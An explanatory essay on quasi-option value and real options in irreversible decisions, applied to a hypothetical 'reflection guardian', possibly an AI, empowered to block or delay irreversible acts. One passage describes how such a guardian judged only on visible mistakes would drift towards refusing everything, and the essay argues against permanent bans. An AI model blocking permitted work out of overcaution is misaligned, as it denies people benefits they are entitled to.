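# The economics of irreversible decisions: quasi-option value, real options and how cautious a reflection guardian should be

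## Irreversible decisions, learning and the idea of a reflection guardian

The economics of irreversible decisions deals with choices that cannot be undone, made by people who expect to know more later. Its central finding is that keeping such a choice open can have a value of its own, which an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists worked this out in the 1970s for dams, forests and roads. The same reasoning bears on a much larger proposal, that humanity put off its most permanent decisions until it has worked out what it values. A *reflection guardian* is a proposed authority, human or AI, that would protect this period of reflection and whose only power would be to block or delay irreversible acts.

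Much of the early work concerned Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho. By 1967 the Idaho Power company had finished three dams there, and other developers were competing for a site further downstream called High Mountain Sheep. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, had chosen a developer in 1962, and the Interior Department, which had a rival plan, sued. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) recounts that the Supreme Court sent the case back in 1967. The commission had mostly compared dams with other dams, and the court also wanted to know whether the public would be better off with no dam, and whether it would be better to build later than at once.

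### Dam or no dam: net present value

A dam costs money now and yields power for decades. Economists compare these costs and benefits by discounting them to their value today. A benefit B that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + i)^t today, where i is the discount rate, roughly the yearly return that the same money could earn elsewhere. At 9 percent, $100 due in thirty years is worth about $7.50 today. When the outcome is uncertain, economists use its expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50.

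Combining the two gives net present value (NPV), the expected, discounted benefits minus costs of acting now rather than never. The usual rule is to go ahead if the NPV is positive.

John Krutilla, an economist who gave expert evidence to the commission in 1969, applied this kind of test to the canyon with two younger colleagues. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) estimated the present value of the High Mountain Sheep dam, before subtracting anything for the loss of the canyon, at $18.5 million with a discount rate of 8 percent, $13.8 million at 9 percent and $9.9 million at 10 percent. Raising the rate by two percentage points thus removed almost half the dam's value. They then calculated how much the untouched canyon would have to yield in its first year for preservation to match the dam. Because they expected demand for wilderness to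 grow and better power stations elsewhere to reduce the dam's advantage, the answer was only about $80,000 at 9 percent. They valued the canyon's fishing and hunting alone at $895,000 a year. The older method, which ignored both trends and left out the canyon's value, would have set the threshold at $2.9 million a year and favored the dam.

The dam failed the test once the canyon's value was included. This settled whether to build, but the court had also asked about building later. In the 1972 model, everyone already knows how costs and benefits will develop, so there is nothing to learn by waiting. Since the dam's advantage only shrinks with time, the best plan in the model is to build immediately or not at all. Fisher and colleagues did state most of what the later theory needed, though outside the mathematics. They remarked that a decision against the dam could be revised if energy costs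 unexpectedly began to rise, while a decision to build it could not.

### Why waiting can be worth something

Suppose, with invented figures in millions of today's dollars, that a dam is worth 100. The valley it would flood is worth either 180 or nothing, with even odds, because nobody yet knows what lives there. The valley's expected value is 90, so the dam has an NPV of +10 and the usual rule is to build. But a ten-year survey would show which value is right. If you wait for the results, you can keep the valley if it is worth 180 and build the dam if it is worth nothing. The expected value of waiting is half of 180 plus half of 100, or 140. Waiting is therefore worth 40 more than building now, even though building now has a positive NPV.

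That 40 comes from the combination of uncertainty about the valley, the irreversibility of flooding it, and the prospect of learning. If any one of these were absent, it would be zero.

| Case | Build now | Wait, then choose | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three present | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| No uncertainty: the valley is worth 90 for sure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| No learning: the odds are still even in ten years | 100 | 100 | 0 |
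| No irreversibility: anyone can remove the dam for free | 140 | 140 | 0 |

The last row is perhaps the least obvious. If removal is free, building now leaves you the same choice as waiting, because you can still read the survey in ten years and take the dam down if the valley proves precious.

The learning must also be able to change the decision. If the valley were worth either 90 or 20, the dam would be the better choice in both cases, and the ten years spent on the survey would be wasted. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, makes the related point that delay gains nothing when time cannot resolve the uncertainty, however much is at stake.

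In this example the 40 is the quasi-option value, the value of being able to use later information, given that one has postponed the irreversible act. The example leaves out the cost of delay. If ten years without the dam's electricity cost 15, the gain from waiting would fall to 25, and if they cost more than 40, building at once would be better.

### How irreversible is irreversible?

In *Reflections on Irreversibility*, Anthony Fisher (2000) recalls two contradictory replies he and his colleague Krutilla met when they first argued that irreversibility matters. One was that everything is irreversible, because time does not run backwards, and the other was that nothing is, because enough money and technique can repair any damage or supply a substitute.

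Irreversibility is better measured by the cost of undoing an act than treated as all or nothing, as both replies do. In the invented dam example, let c be the cost of removing the dam and restoring the valley, including the wasted construction. There is an even chance that you will want to do this, so waiting saves you half of c on average, or 15 if c is 30. The gain grows until c reaches 80 and then stays at 40, because the valley at its best is worth only 80 more than the dam and nobody would pay more than that to restore it. An act therefore counts as irreversible here if nobody can undo its effects later, or if undoing them would cost more than anyone would pay, even if engineers could still take the dam down.

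Real cases range from easily reversed to irreversible. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, start with a manufacturer who makes too much of something and makes less in the next run. An oversized factory is harder to correct, because the owner cannot quickly turn it back into money. The geysers of Yellowstone are at the far end. Congress can repeal the law that protects them at any time, but if power stations drew off the hot water and the underground pressure fell, no later law would bring back Old Faithful.

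Dams are harder to reverse than they look. Silt settles behind the wall, and soaked banks can slide into the reservoir when the water level drops, as happened at the Brownlee Reservoir in Hells Canyon. Removing the dam therefore leaves a valley with different ground, on which different things will grow. Some people would also reject even a perfect copy of the original valley. Fisher and Krutilla compare them to art collectors, for whom the mere suspicion of forgery ruins a painting. If they are right about such visitors, the cost of undoing an act depends partly on whose losses are counted.

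Some damage also repairs itself. An online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, separates effects that fade once people stop causing them from effects that somebody must work to reverse. In 1972, Fisher and colleagues modelled developed land as reverting to the wild at a steady yearly rate, but they suspected that nature would often be too slow to help. A felled old-growth forest can take centuries to return, and hardy grasses may replace it permanently.

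None of this rules out irreversible acts. Fisher says explicitly that irreversibility changes the calculation but still leaves a trade-off. Sometimes holding back is hard to reverse too. If warming proves mild, money spent on cutting greenhouse gas emissions is hard to recover, but if it proves severe, the gases emitted during a delay will stay in the air for a very long time. "Wait and see" doesn't settle whether to put off the spending or the emissions.

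### From forests to investment

Krutilla pointed out in 1967 that a natural area that is preserved can still be developed later, but not the reverse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, turned this asymmetry into a formal model that includes learning. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same idea independently from a plan for a ring highway around Paris that would have cut through public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will take irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. In the invented dam example, comparing averages favours building by 100 to 90 and hides the fact that building is a bad mistake in half of all cases.

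Economists who study business investment reached a related idea through finance. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observes that most investment spending is sunk, and that firms can usually delay it while they wait for news about prices and costs. Economists then calculated how profitable a project must look before a firm should invest.

It is still fairly unclear how much waiting is worth in practice, at least outside finance. The OECD chapter cites only a handful of environmental estimates. One, for forests in Costa Rica, found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but this mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world, so option value does not always decide the matter.

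### The long reflection

The largest proposed application is to the human future as a whole. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a definition from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford group of philosophers and economists. It describes a long period, "perhaps tens of thousands of years", in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value before deciding on something immense and irreversible, such as whether to spread to the stars. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* lists other proposed lengths, including "centuries (or more)" from the philosopher Toby Ord and perhaps a million years from William MacAskill. Both men place the period after humanity has reduced existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of its prospects, to a very low level. Proponents would let people go on doing minor things, and things that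 everyone is already confident are good, in the meantime.

The long reflection involves all three ingredients. People are uncertain about what is valuable, settling other galaxies would be very hard to reverse, and reflection is supposed to bring learning. But while a survey of a valley uncovers facts that matter by standards people already have, the long reflection is meant to improve the standards themselves. The arithmetic still applies, provided that later judgments are better and could lead to a different choice. If people were as divided after centuries of philosophy as before, the case would resemble the third row of the table, and waiting would have gained nothing.

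The main objection is that the period could not begin without the decisions it is meant to postpone. According to the EA Forum entry, which cites critiques by Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, almost eliminating existential risk would probably require large, irreversible choices about global government, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. Hanson also worries that the period might never end. An authority strong enough to hold back lasting change for centuries would amount to a world government, and people raised under it might come to think a static world ideal. If ending the period required a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

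This seems to me a serious objection to a clean two-stage plan, with safety first and reflection afterwards, but less damaging to the idea of waiting as such. It shows that creating a guardian may itself be hard to undo, and that the founders would have to test their own project the way they meant to test everyone else's.

### What the guardian has to get right

A guardian of this kind would review proposed acts and stop or delay the irreversible ones, but it would not decide what is valuable or what humanity should build. It must rule before anyone knows for certain which acts are irreversible. A probe launched fast enough towards another galaxy is an easy case because it cannot be recalled. A new form of government or a change to human biology is much harder to judge, and the difficulty of reversing it may become clear only after people have lived with it. The hardest cases are small changes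 that are each easy to reverse but add up, over a few decades, to something too difficult to reverse. There may be no single change in the series that deserves to be stopped.

So the guardian will make two kinds of mistakes. A *false block* stops an act that was reversible or would have been beneficial. A *false permit* allows an act that turns out to be both harmful and irreversible. Blocking a harmful but reversible act still counts as a false block, because people could have tried it, learned from it and undone it.

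A false permit is by definition irreversible. A false block often does more harm than it seems to, because lifting it the next year does not bring back the benefits lost in the meantime, and sometimes the opportunity has gone as well. False blocks are also harder to notice, because hardly anyone will miss a medicine that nobody was allowed to develop, whereas everyone can see a flooded valley. A guardian judged only on its visible mistakes would therefore drift towards refusing everything.

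## Calculating the value of waiting with two dates

The invented dam example gives the value of waiting for one set of numbers, and Arrow and Fisher's model gives it for the general case. In the model, a planner decides today whether to develop a piece of wild land or preserve it, and later learns what the land is worth in each use. Development is irreversible, so the planner can choose again only if the land was preserved.

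The model is deliberately simple. The planner develops all of the land or none of it, and has no uncertainty left by the second date. Learning is passive, meaning it comes with time whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, defend this assumption for wild land, because biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing it. They concede that it fails for an oil company off the California coast, which may have to drill to find out whether there is oil.

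### Choosing before or after the news

Let p and d be what the land yields between the two dates if the planner preserves it or develops it, respectively. The planner knows both. Let P and D be what the land will yield from the second date onwards if preserved or developed, discounted to today. The planner does not know these yet. E[ ] is the expected value of the expression in brackets, and max( ) is the largest of the values in parentheses.

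Developing now is worth d + E[D], because the planner is then stuck with D however it turns out. Preserving now is worth p plus the value of the second choice, which depends on whether the planner expects to learn anything:

- without learning, p + max(E[P], E[D])
- with learning, p + E[max(P, D)]

These expressions have the same ingredients in a different order. A planner who will learn nothing has to average first and then pick the use with the better average. A planner who will learn the truth can pick the better use in each possible case, so the averaging comes last. The quasi-option value (QOV) is the difference:

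QOV = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

In the dam example, where D is 100 and P is either 180 or 0, the first term is 140 and the second is 100, so their difference is the 40 found earlier.

### Why it is never negative

The larger of P and D is always at least P, so its average is at least the average of P. By the same argument, its average is also at least the average of D. E[max(P, D)] is therefore at least the larger of the two averages, so the QOV cannot be negative.

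Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, the theorem that the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as its value at the average input. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph.

The dam example shows why this applies. A graph of the value of the best choice against the value of the valley is flat at 100 until the valley is worth as much as the dam, then rises one for one. A straight line can be drawn from the left end of the graph, where the valley is worth nothing and the best choice is worth 100, to the point where both are worth 180. At the valley's average value of 90, the line is at 140 and the graph is at 100, and the QOV is the gap of 40 between them.

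The gap exists only because the line spans the kink at 100. In the earlier variant, with a valley worth either 90 or 20, both points are on the flat part and the gap disappears. Graham-Tomasi's survey *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) reaches the same conclusion in a model with many dates. If all the possible news is good, or all of it is bad, the prospect of hearing it doesn't change today's decision.

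The graph bends because the planner can choose after hearing the news. Risk aversion plays no part in the calculation. A risk-averse person might prefer a sure 45 to an even chance of 100 or nothing, but the planner in the model considers only the average amount of money.

The QOV can also be calculated from the mistake that the survey would prevent. Let q be the probability that the valley is precious. A planner who leans towards the dam gains 80 from the survey if the valley proves precious, so the expected gain is 80q. A planner who leans towards the valley gains 100 if it proves worthless, so the expected gain is 100(1 − q). The QOV is the smaller of these two amounts. It is zero when q is 0, rises to about 44 when q is 5/9, where dam and valley have the same average value, and falls back to zero when q is 1. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance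 Framework* (2015) finds the same tent shape by restating the model in terms of financial options.

For given stakes, a reflection guardian therefore gains most from waiting for better judgment when the case is close. If nearly everything already points one way, waiting can still be worth a great deal, but only if an unlikely surprise would have enormous consequences.

### What goes wrong with averages

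The two formulas also explain Henry's result about planners who rely on averages. Such a planner uses the no-learning formula even though learning will happen. A project is approved only if developing now is worth more than preserving now. Learning raises the value of preserving now by exactly the QOV but doesn't change the value of developing now. So the averaging planner will approve every project that a planner who accounts for learning would approve, and some that the other would reject.

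Henry's ring highway can illustrate the calculation with invented figures. At the second date, the road is worth 100 and the forest is worth either 180 or nothing, at even odds. Opening the road ten years early is worth 20 more than keeping the forest for those ten years. A planner who uses the forest's average value of 90 compares 120 for building now with 100 for building later, and builds now. A planner who expects to learn by the second date how much Parisians will value the forest can then choose between keeping it for 180 and building the road for 100. Waiting is therefore worth 140 on average, so this planner waits.

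If the early years of the road were worth 50 rather than 20, building now would be worth 150 and both planners would build. The averaging planner makes the wrong choice only if the early benefit is between 0 and 40, and the QOV is the width of that range, 40.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, worked through a partly real, partly invented case that shows how wide the band might be in practice. A deliberate search high in the Sierra de Manantlán, in the Mexican state of Jalisco, had turned up a perennial wild relative of corn that is immune to several major corn viruses. They asked, in effect, what it would have been worth just before the discovery to keep the choice about that land open.

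The calculation uses estimates of supply and demand for corn in the United States. It assumes a one-in-four chance that preserving the land would lead to cheaper corn, with a benefit of at most $6.82 billion a year, and a 90 percent chance that developing it would bring some benefit, up to $7 billion. On average, future development is worth $3.111 billion and future preservation only $0.763 billion. Even so, the option value is $0.328 billion. Immediate development would be right only if its current benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than this amount, whereas a planner who considered only average future benefits would go ahead for any surplus.

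The odds and the value of development are assumptions, so the result is not an estimate of what those mountains are worth. But even when one option's average value is about four times the other's, as it is here, the QOV can be more than a tenth of the favored option's value.

Some survey evidence also suggests that people want substantial compensation for giving up the chance to learn. The OECD chapter describes a study by Corrigan and colleagues of cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. It estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to an improvement at once instead of taking another year to find out what it was worth to them. The estimate was more than 75 percent of the total they were willing to pay. But the study had only 158 respondents, and they answered a questionnaire rather than spending their own money.

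### A value of information, on one condition

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, explained the QOV as the value of information conditional on not having developed yet. News about P and D is worth the QOV to a planner who has preserved the land, but it is worth nothing to one who has developed it, because that planner gets D whatever the news is.

The condition matters, because the ordinary value of information has no such condition. It compares the best plan with the news to the best plan without it, and the best plan may be to develop at once. The ring road shows the difference:

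| Early benefit of the road | Best plan without news | Best plan with news | Ordinary value of the news | QOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 140 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 120 | 140 | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 150 | 150 | 0 | 40 |

The QOV is 40 in every row, but in the last row the news is useless because the right decision is to build before it arrives. Fisher and Hanemann show that the QOV is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information. A planner who paid for a study based on the QOV alone could easily pay too much.

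The last row also explains a dispute from the 1980s. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that the QOV could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied in 1985 that he had confused the QOV with the net benefit of preservation, which also counts what the planner gives up by waiting. When the early benefit is 50, the net benefit of preservation is 140 minus 150, or −10, but the QOV is still 40. Both sides could agree that building at once is sometimes right.

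They also describe the QOV as a shadow tax, an imaginary charge on immediate development that would lead a planner who ignores learning to the right decision. Suppose the averaging planner faces a tax of 40 for building the ring road now. When the early benefit is 20, building is worth 80 after the tax and waiting is worth 100, so the planner waits. When the early benefit is 50, building is worth 110 after the tax, so the planner builds. According to Graham-Tomasi, the tax can differ from the conditional value of information when the planner can develop part of the land.

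A tax of this kind would suit a guardian that had to act through people who don't consider what they might learn later. The guardian could let them keep their usual methods and add a charge for irreversibility. But it would have to recalculate the charge for each act, because the QOV depends on what the news could be and how people would respond to it.

### When to act now

Most appraisals start from the NPV. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, works out what has to be set against it. Consider four values:

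- A, the value of acting now
- N, the value of never acting
- L, the value of holding off today and choosing later without any news
- W, the value of holding off today and choosing later with news

The NPV is A − N. The simple option value (SOV), the value of still being able to act later even if nothing new is learned, is L − N. The QOV is W − L. Acting now is right if A is larger than W, and the gap between them splits into these three parts:

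W − A = (W − L) + (L − N) − (A − N) = QOV + SOV − NPV

So the planner should act now only if the NPV exceeds QOV + SOV. The usual rule, to act if the NPV is positive, is correct when QOV and SOV are both zero.

Traeger illustrates this with a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to pay 4 or nothing. Never doing the project is worth 0. The discount factor β, between 0 and 1, is today's value of one unit received at the second date. It equals the usual 1 / (1 + i)^t, where i is the discount rate and t is the length of the wait.

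Acting now costs 1 and pays 2 on average, so the NPV is 1. If the planner waits and learns nothing, the project still has an expected net value of 1 at the second date, which is worth β today, so the SOV is β. If the planner waits and learns the outcome, there is an even chance of investing 1 to get 4, a net gain worth 3β today, and an even chance of not investing and gaining nothing. The average is 3β/2. Subtracting the SOV of β leaves a QOV of β/2.

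The QOV arises because, in half of all cases, the news saves the planner from spending 1 at the second date on a failure.

Waiting is right if β/2 + β is greater than 1, that is, if β exceeds 2/3. With β at 0.9 the sum is 1.35, so waiting is better than acting now by 0.35. With β at 0.5 the sum is 0.75, so waiting is worse by 0.25.

The planner should wait if the QOV, which is the value of the news, exceeds the loss from delay. A planner who waits loses only NPV − SOV, not the whole NPV, because the project will still be there. In this example the QOV is β/2 and the loss is 1 − β. With β at 0.9, these are 0.45 and 0.1, so waiting is right even though the QOV is well below the NPV of 1.

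The condition on β also limits how long the planner should wait for news. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, β falls to 2/3 after a little more than eight years, so the planner should wait if the news will arrive sooner than that and act now if it will take longer.

News may also fail to arrive. Suppose the planner will know the outcome by the second date only with probability r. Without news, the planner will go ahead anyway, because the project is good on average. The QOV then shrinks to rβ/2, and waiting is right if β exceeds 2 / (2 + r). At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a 50 percent chance of news justifies waiting up to about four and a half years, and a 10 percent chance justifies waiting up to one year.

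These numbers pose a problem for a long reflection. If a guardian put this project on hold for a thousand years, β would stay above 2/3 only with a discount rate below about 0.04 percent a year, even if the answer were certain to come. Supporters of a long reflection would reply that the far future should hardly be discounted, and that the acts they have in mind could lose far more than their cost. Both replies are reasonable, but the case for waiting then depends on these claims about β and the payoffs.

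### Projects that break even, and projects that lose

If the project pays 2 instead of 4 when it succeeds, and still costs 1, acting now yields nothing on average, so the NPV is 0. Acting later without news also yields nothing on average, so the SOV is 0 too. With news, the planner invests only in the good case, for a net gain of 1 at the second date, and the QOV is again β/2.

A planner with no chance of learning anything new would be indifferent between acting now and waiting. Since delay loses nothing here, any chance to learn, however small or distant, makes waiting the better choice. The QOV is therefore most decisive when the ordinary calculation favours neither option, and in such cases even a very long reflection can be justified.

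If a success pays only 1.5, the NPV is −0.25, which is enough reason to turn the project down today without considering option value. The QOV is still β/4, because in the good case investing later would bring a net gain of 0.5. Turning the project down forever would forfeit that value.

The case for waiting is a case for postponing an act and deciding again later, so it does not support letting a guardian ban the act permanently. In the project that pays 4 or nothing, with β at 0.9, postponing is worth 1.35, acting now is worth 1, and a ban is worth 0. If people would act now without a guardian, postponing the act raises the expected value and banning it lowers it. The OECD chapter makes the corresponding point about forests, that waiting is better than committing to preserve a forest forever as long as there is some chance that development will turn out to be the better use.

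A guardian could also impose a ban without deciding to. If it postpones an act and never reviews the decision, people get N, whatever the guardian intended, because the SOV and QOV exist only if somebody makes the second choice.

### Three things called option value

The literature uses "option value" for three different quantities, and two of them have often passed for one another.

The oldest meaning of "option value" comes from the economist Burton Weisbrod, who in 1964 described the value of keeping something available to people who are not sure they will want it. Economists later defined this value as the most a person would pay today for guaranteed access, minus the average benefit the person expects from using it. The difference comes from attitudes to risk and does not depend on anyone learning anything. Bishop (1982) argued in *Option value* that it can be positive, negative or zero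 for a risk-averse person. Suppose you would visit a park only in years when you had money to spare. A pass that you buy in advance costs the same in lean years, when you need the money more, so you might offer less for it than your visits are worth on average. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to their term to distinguish it from this one.

The third quantity, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, comes from the study of business investment. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book made the approach widely known, define it as the value of being able to act now or later, with learning, minus the value of having to act now or never. In the letters used above, it is max(A, W) − max(A, N). The planner should wait if it is positive and use the ordinary NPV rule if it is zero.

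Fisher argued in 1997, and in print in 2000, that this was the same thing as the QOV. The claim was attractive because it would have let environmental economists use the much larger body of results on investment, including the thresholds for acts that are possible at any time. The proof treated max(A, W) − max(A, L) as W − L, which is valid only if the planner would wait whether or not they expected news. In the project that pays 4 or nothing, a planner who expected no news would act at once, since A is 1 and L is only β. The correct difference is then 3β/2 − 1, whereas the QOV is β/2.

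Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaw by splitting the Dixit–Pindyck value into the QOV and a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from acting later instead of now when there is no news. In the example, the postponement value is β − 1, which is negative. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, showed that the two sides had considered different cases. Fisher's equation holds if the planner would have waited even without news, provided that both calculations assign the same value to waiting. Mensink and Requate had assumed a planner who would act at once if there were no news. According to the 2015 *Finance Framework* paper, Fisher conceded in 2005 that the two values are equal only in special cases.

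Traeger gives a formula that covers all the cases, including those where waiting is wrong. These are the values for the projects above:

| Payoff if it succeeds | β | NPV | SOV | QOV | Dixit–Pindyck value | Best choice today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Act |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 | Wait |

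In the first row, the two option values differ by 0.1, which is the cost of delay. The difference equals this cost whenever the NPV is positive and waiting is the right choice, because the Dixit–Pindyck value subtracts the cost of delay and the QOV does not.

Dixit and Pindyck's example, a factory that makes one widget a year, shows the same thing with more realistic figures. The factory costs 1,600. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year the price will be either 300 or 100 forever, with equal chances. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building now has an NPV of 600. Building next year regardless of the price is worth 545, and building next year only if the price has gone up is worth 773. The QOV is the difference between these last two values, about 227, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 773 − 600, or 173. The two measures differ by about 55, which is what the firm loses by starting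 a year late.

The confusion has persisted despite the correction. The OECD chapter cites Traeger's distinction at the start, but its conclusion says that economists came to recognise the two values as the same. Its formula for the QOV is the value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving forever, whichever is higher. When waiting is the right choice, this formula gives the Dixit–Pindyck value instead.

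A guardian should probably calculate the QOV and SOV separately rather than use only the Dixit–Pindyck value. The *Finance Framework* paper sees little use for the QOV in applied work, and Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value gives the simpler rule, but Traeger also points out that the QOV and SOV together reveal more about the trade-off. That seems more important here because the most doubtful number in the calculation, how much a long reflection would teach anyone, enters only through the QOV. A guardian can halve the QOV, or set it to zero, and see whether the decision to block still stands.

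### Counting the same value twice

The QOV measures, in money, how much a planner gains by taking account of future news instead of ignoring it. The OECD chapter warns against counting it as another benefit of preservation, alongside timber, clean water and tourism, and cites a textbook by Freeman and colleagues that describes it as a benefit of deciding better. A planner who has already compared acting now with waiting, and has worked out what to do after each possible piece of news, has no reason to calculate the QOV.

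Adding QOV again can reverse the decision. For the project that pays 4 or nothing, with β at 0.6, acting now is worth 1 and waiting with news is worth 0.9, so the planner should act. The 0.9 already includes a QOV of 0.3. Someone who adds another 0.3 "for irreversibility" will value waiting at 1.2 and delay the project, losing 0.1. With this mistake, waiting seems right whenever β exceeds 1/2 instead of 2/3. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the planner would wait up to fourteen years for an answer instead of up to eight.

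The analyst should add the QOV once if they valued the wait using averages, as Fisher and Hanemann say cost-benefit analysts commonly do, because that method leaves it out. They should not add it to a value from a decision tree, which sets out each later choice and what the planner will know by then, or to a Dixit–Pindyck value.

A guardian would therefore have to ask how the people who submitted an appraisal calculated the value of waiting. Two appraisals of the same act could give different figures simply because only one included the value of later knowledge. If the guardian added the same margin for irreversibility to both, it would correct the appraisal that left that value out but count that value twice in the other, and so would wrongly block some acts.

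## Setting a threshold when the act can be taken at any time

In a two-date model, a planner compares acting now with acting at one later date, but most real decisions have no fixed second date. A company that owns a copper deposit can choose each year whether to open the mine or keep waiting. It needs to know how good the project must look before it gives up the right to wait.

McDonald and Siegel (1982) worked out a formula for this threshold in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, and Dixit and Pindyck later took it up. The paper begins with a canal that would permanently damage the ecology of Everglades National Park. The formula gives the margin by which the canal's benefits should exceed its costs before anyone digs.

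### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose the future benefits of undertaking a project today have a present value V, which changes as news arrives. In the model, V follows a *geometric Brownian motion*, meaning that its percentage change over any short period is a steady average growth plus a random shock that does not depend on earlier shocks. Undertaking the project costs a fixed, unrecoverable sum I, and the right to undertake it never expires.

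Since there is no deadline, a firm that sees the same V next year faces exactly the same decision. The best plan is therefore to pick one level, C, and act the first time V reaches it. The firm then gains C − I, but at an unknown date. McDonald and Siegel use a standard result about random movements, that the average value today of one unit received when V first reaches C is (V/C)^k. The number k is larger than 1 and depends on how V moves. The plan is worth

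(C − I) × (V/C)^k

A higher C brings a larger gain, but later, and perhaps never. If the project costs 1 and is worth exactly 1 today, and k is 2, the possible plans compare as follows:

| Act when V reaches | Gain at that moment | Discount for the wait | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

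The best level is 2. For any k, setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives the general rule, which is to act when V reaches

I × k/(k − 1)

To find k, note that the right to invest pays nothing while the firm holds it. Its value must therefore grow, on average, at the discount rate i. That value is proportional to V^k, and V^k grows on average at (i − δ)k + ½σ²k(k − 1). Setting this equal to i gives a quadratic equation:

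½σ²k(k − 1) + (i − δ)k − i = 0

The larger of its two roots is the one that matters:

k = ½ − (i − δ)/σ² + √( [(i − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2i/σ² )

The volatility σ is the standard deviation of V's yearly percentage changes. The yield lost by waiting, δ, is like the dividend on a share. A shareholder earns dividends and any rise in the share price, but someone who holds only an option to buy the share misses the dividends. Pindyck gives the example of an apartment building, where δ is the rent as a share of the building's value. The rest of the return, i − δ, is the average growth of V, which also benefits a firm that is still waiting. If δ were zero, the firm would lose nothing by waiting and would never invest, however valuable the project became.

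### How large the margin is

The first three rows of this table vary the volatility and the lost yield, and the last two vary the discount rate.

| Discount rate i | Lost yield δ | Volatility σ | k | Threshold, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 4% | 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 |
| 4% | 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |
| 8% | 4% | 20% | 1.56 | 2.78 |
| 8% | 8% | 20% | 2.56 | 1.64 |

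In the first row, an investor should wait until a project that costs 1 million is worth 2 million. These assumptions are not extreme, since McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the stock market at 20 percent a year, and Pindyck considers 20 to 30 percent conservative for many projects.

With k at 2 and a cost of 1, the right to invest is worth V²/4, where V is the project's current value. If V is 1.5, acting now yields 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.56. The Dixit–Pindyck option value is the difference, about 0.06, and it shrinks to zero when V reaches 2.

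Higher volatility makes the right to invest more valuable but delays its use. Pindyck thinks this explains why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases in the mid-1980s but spent less on developing them, at a time when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict.

The last two rows explain why Pindyck finds that a higher discount rate raises the threshold, while McDonald and Siegel find the opposite. Pindyck keeps the lost yield constant, so a higher discount rate goes with faster growth in V, which makes waiting more attractive. McDonald and Siegel keep the growth of V constant, so a higher rate only makes later gains worth less.

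Part of the margin can come from growth in V rather than from learning. In the first row, V does not grow on average, so waiting without news would gain nothing and the whole margin is due to news. If the lost yield were 2 percent instead of 4, V would grow by 2 percent a year on average and the threshold would be 3.4 times cost. With that growth but no uncertainty, the threshold would still be i/δ, or 2 times cost, because a growing project can be worth postponing for its growth alone. For a guardian, setting σ to zero here is equivalent to setting the QOV to zero in the case with two dates.

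### Only bad news gives waiting its value

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) showed that the value of waiting depends on how badly a project might turn out, not how well. A firm that invests today will enjoy the good outcomes anyway, and gives up only the chance to avoid the bad ones. Bernanke's rule is to invest if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next news will reveal a mistake times the expected size of that mistake.

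In Dixit and Pindyck's example, a widget factory costs 1,600 and will sell its widgets for either 300 or 100 from next year. If the price falls, a firm that has already built owns future output worth 1,000 today, but by waiting it could have avoided an outlay worth 1,455 today. The mistake costs about 455 and has an even chance of happening, so its expected cost is 227. This is the QOV found earlier, and it exceeds the 55 that a year's delay costs.

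Suppose the good price is 1,000 instead of 300. The NPV of building at once rises from 600 to 4,100, but the expected mistake is still 227 and the delay still costs 55, so the firm should still wait. If instead the bad price is 140 rather than 100, the expected mistake falls to 27, which is less than the cost of delay, so the firm should build immediately.

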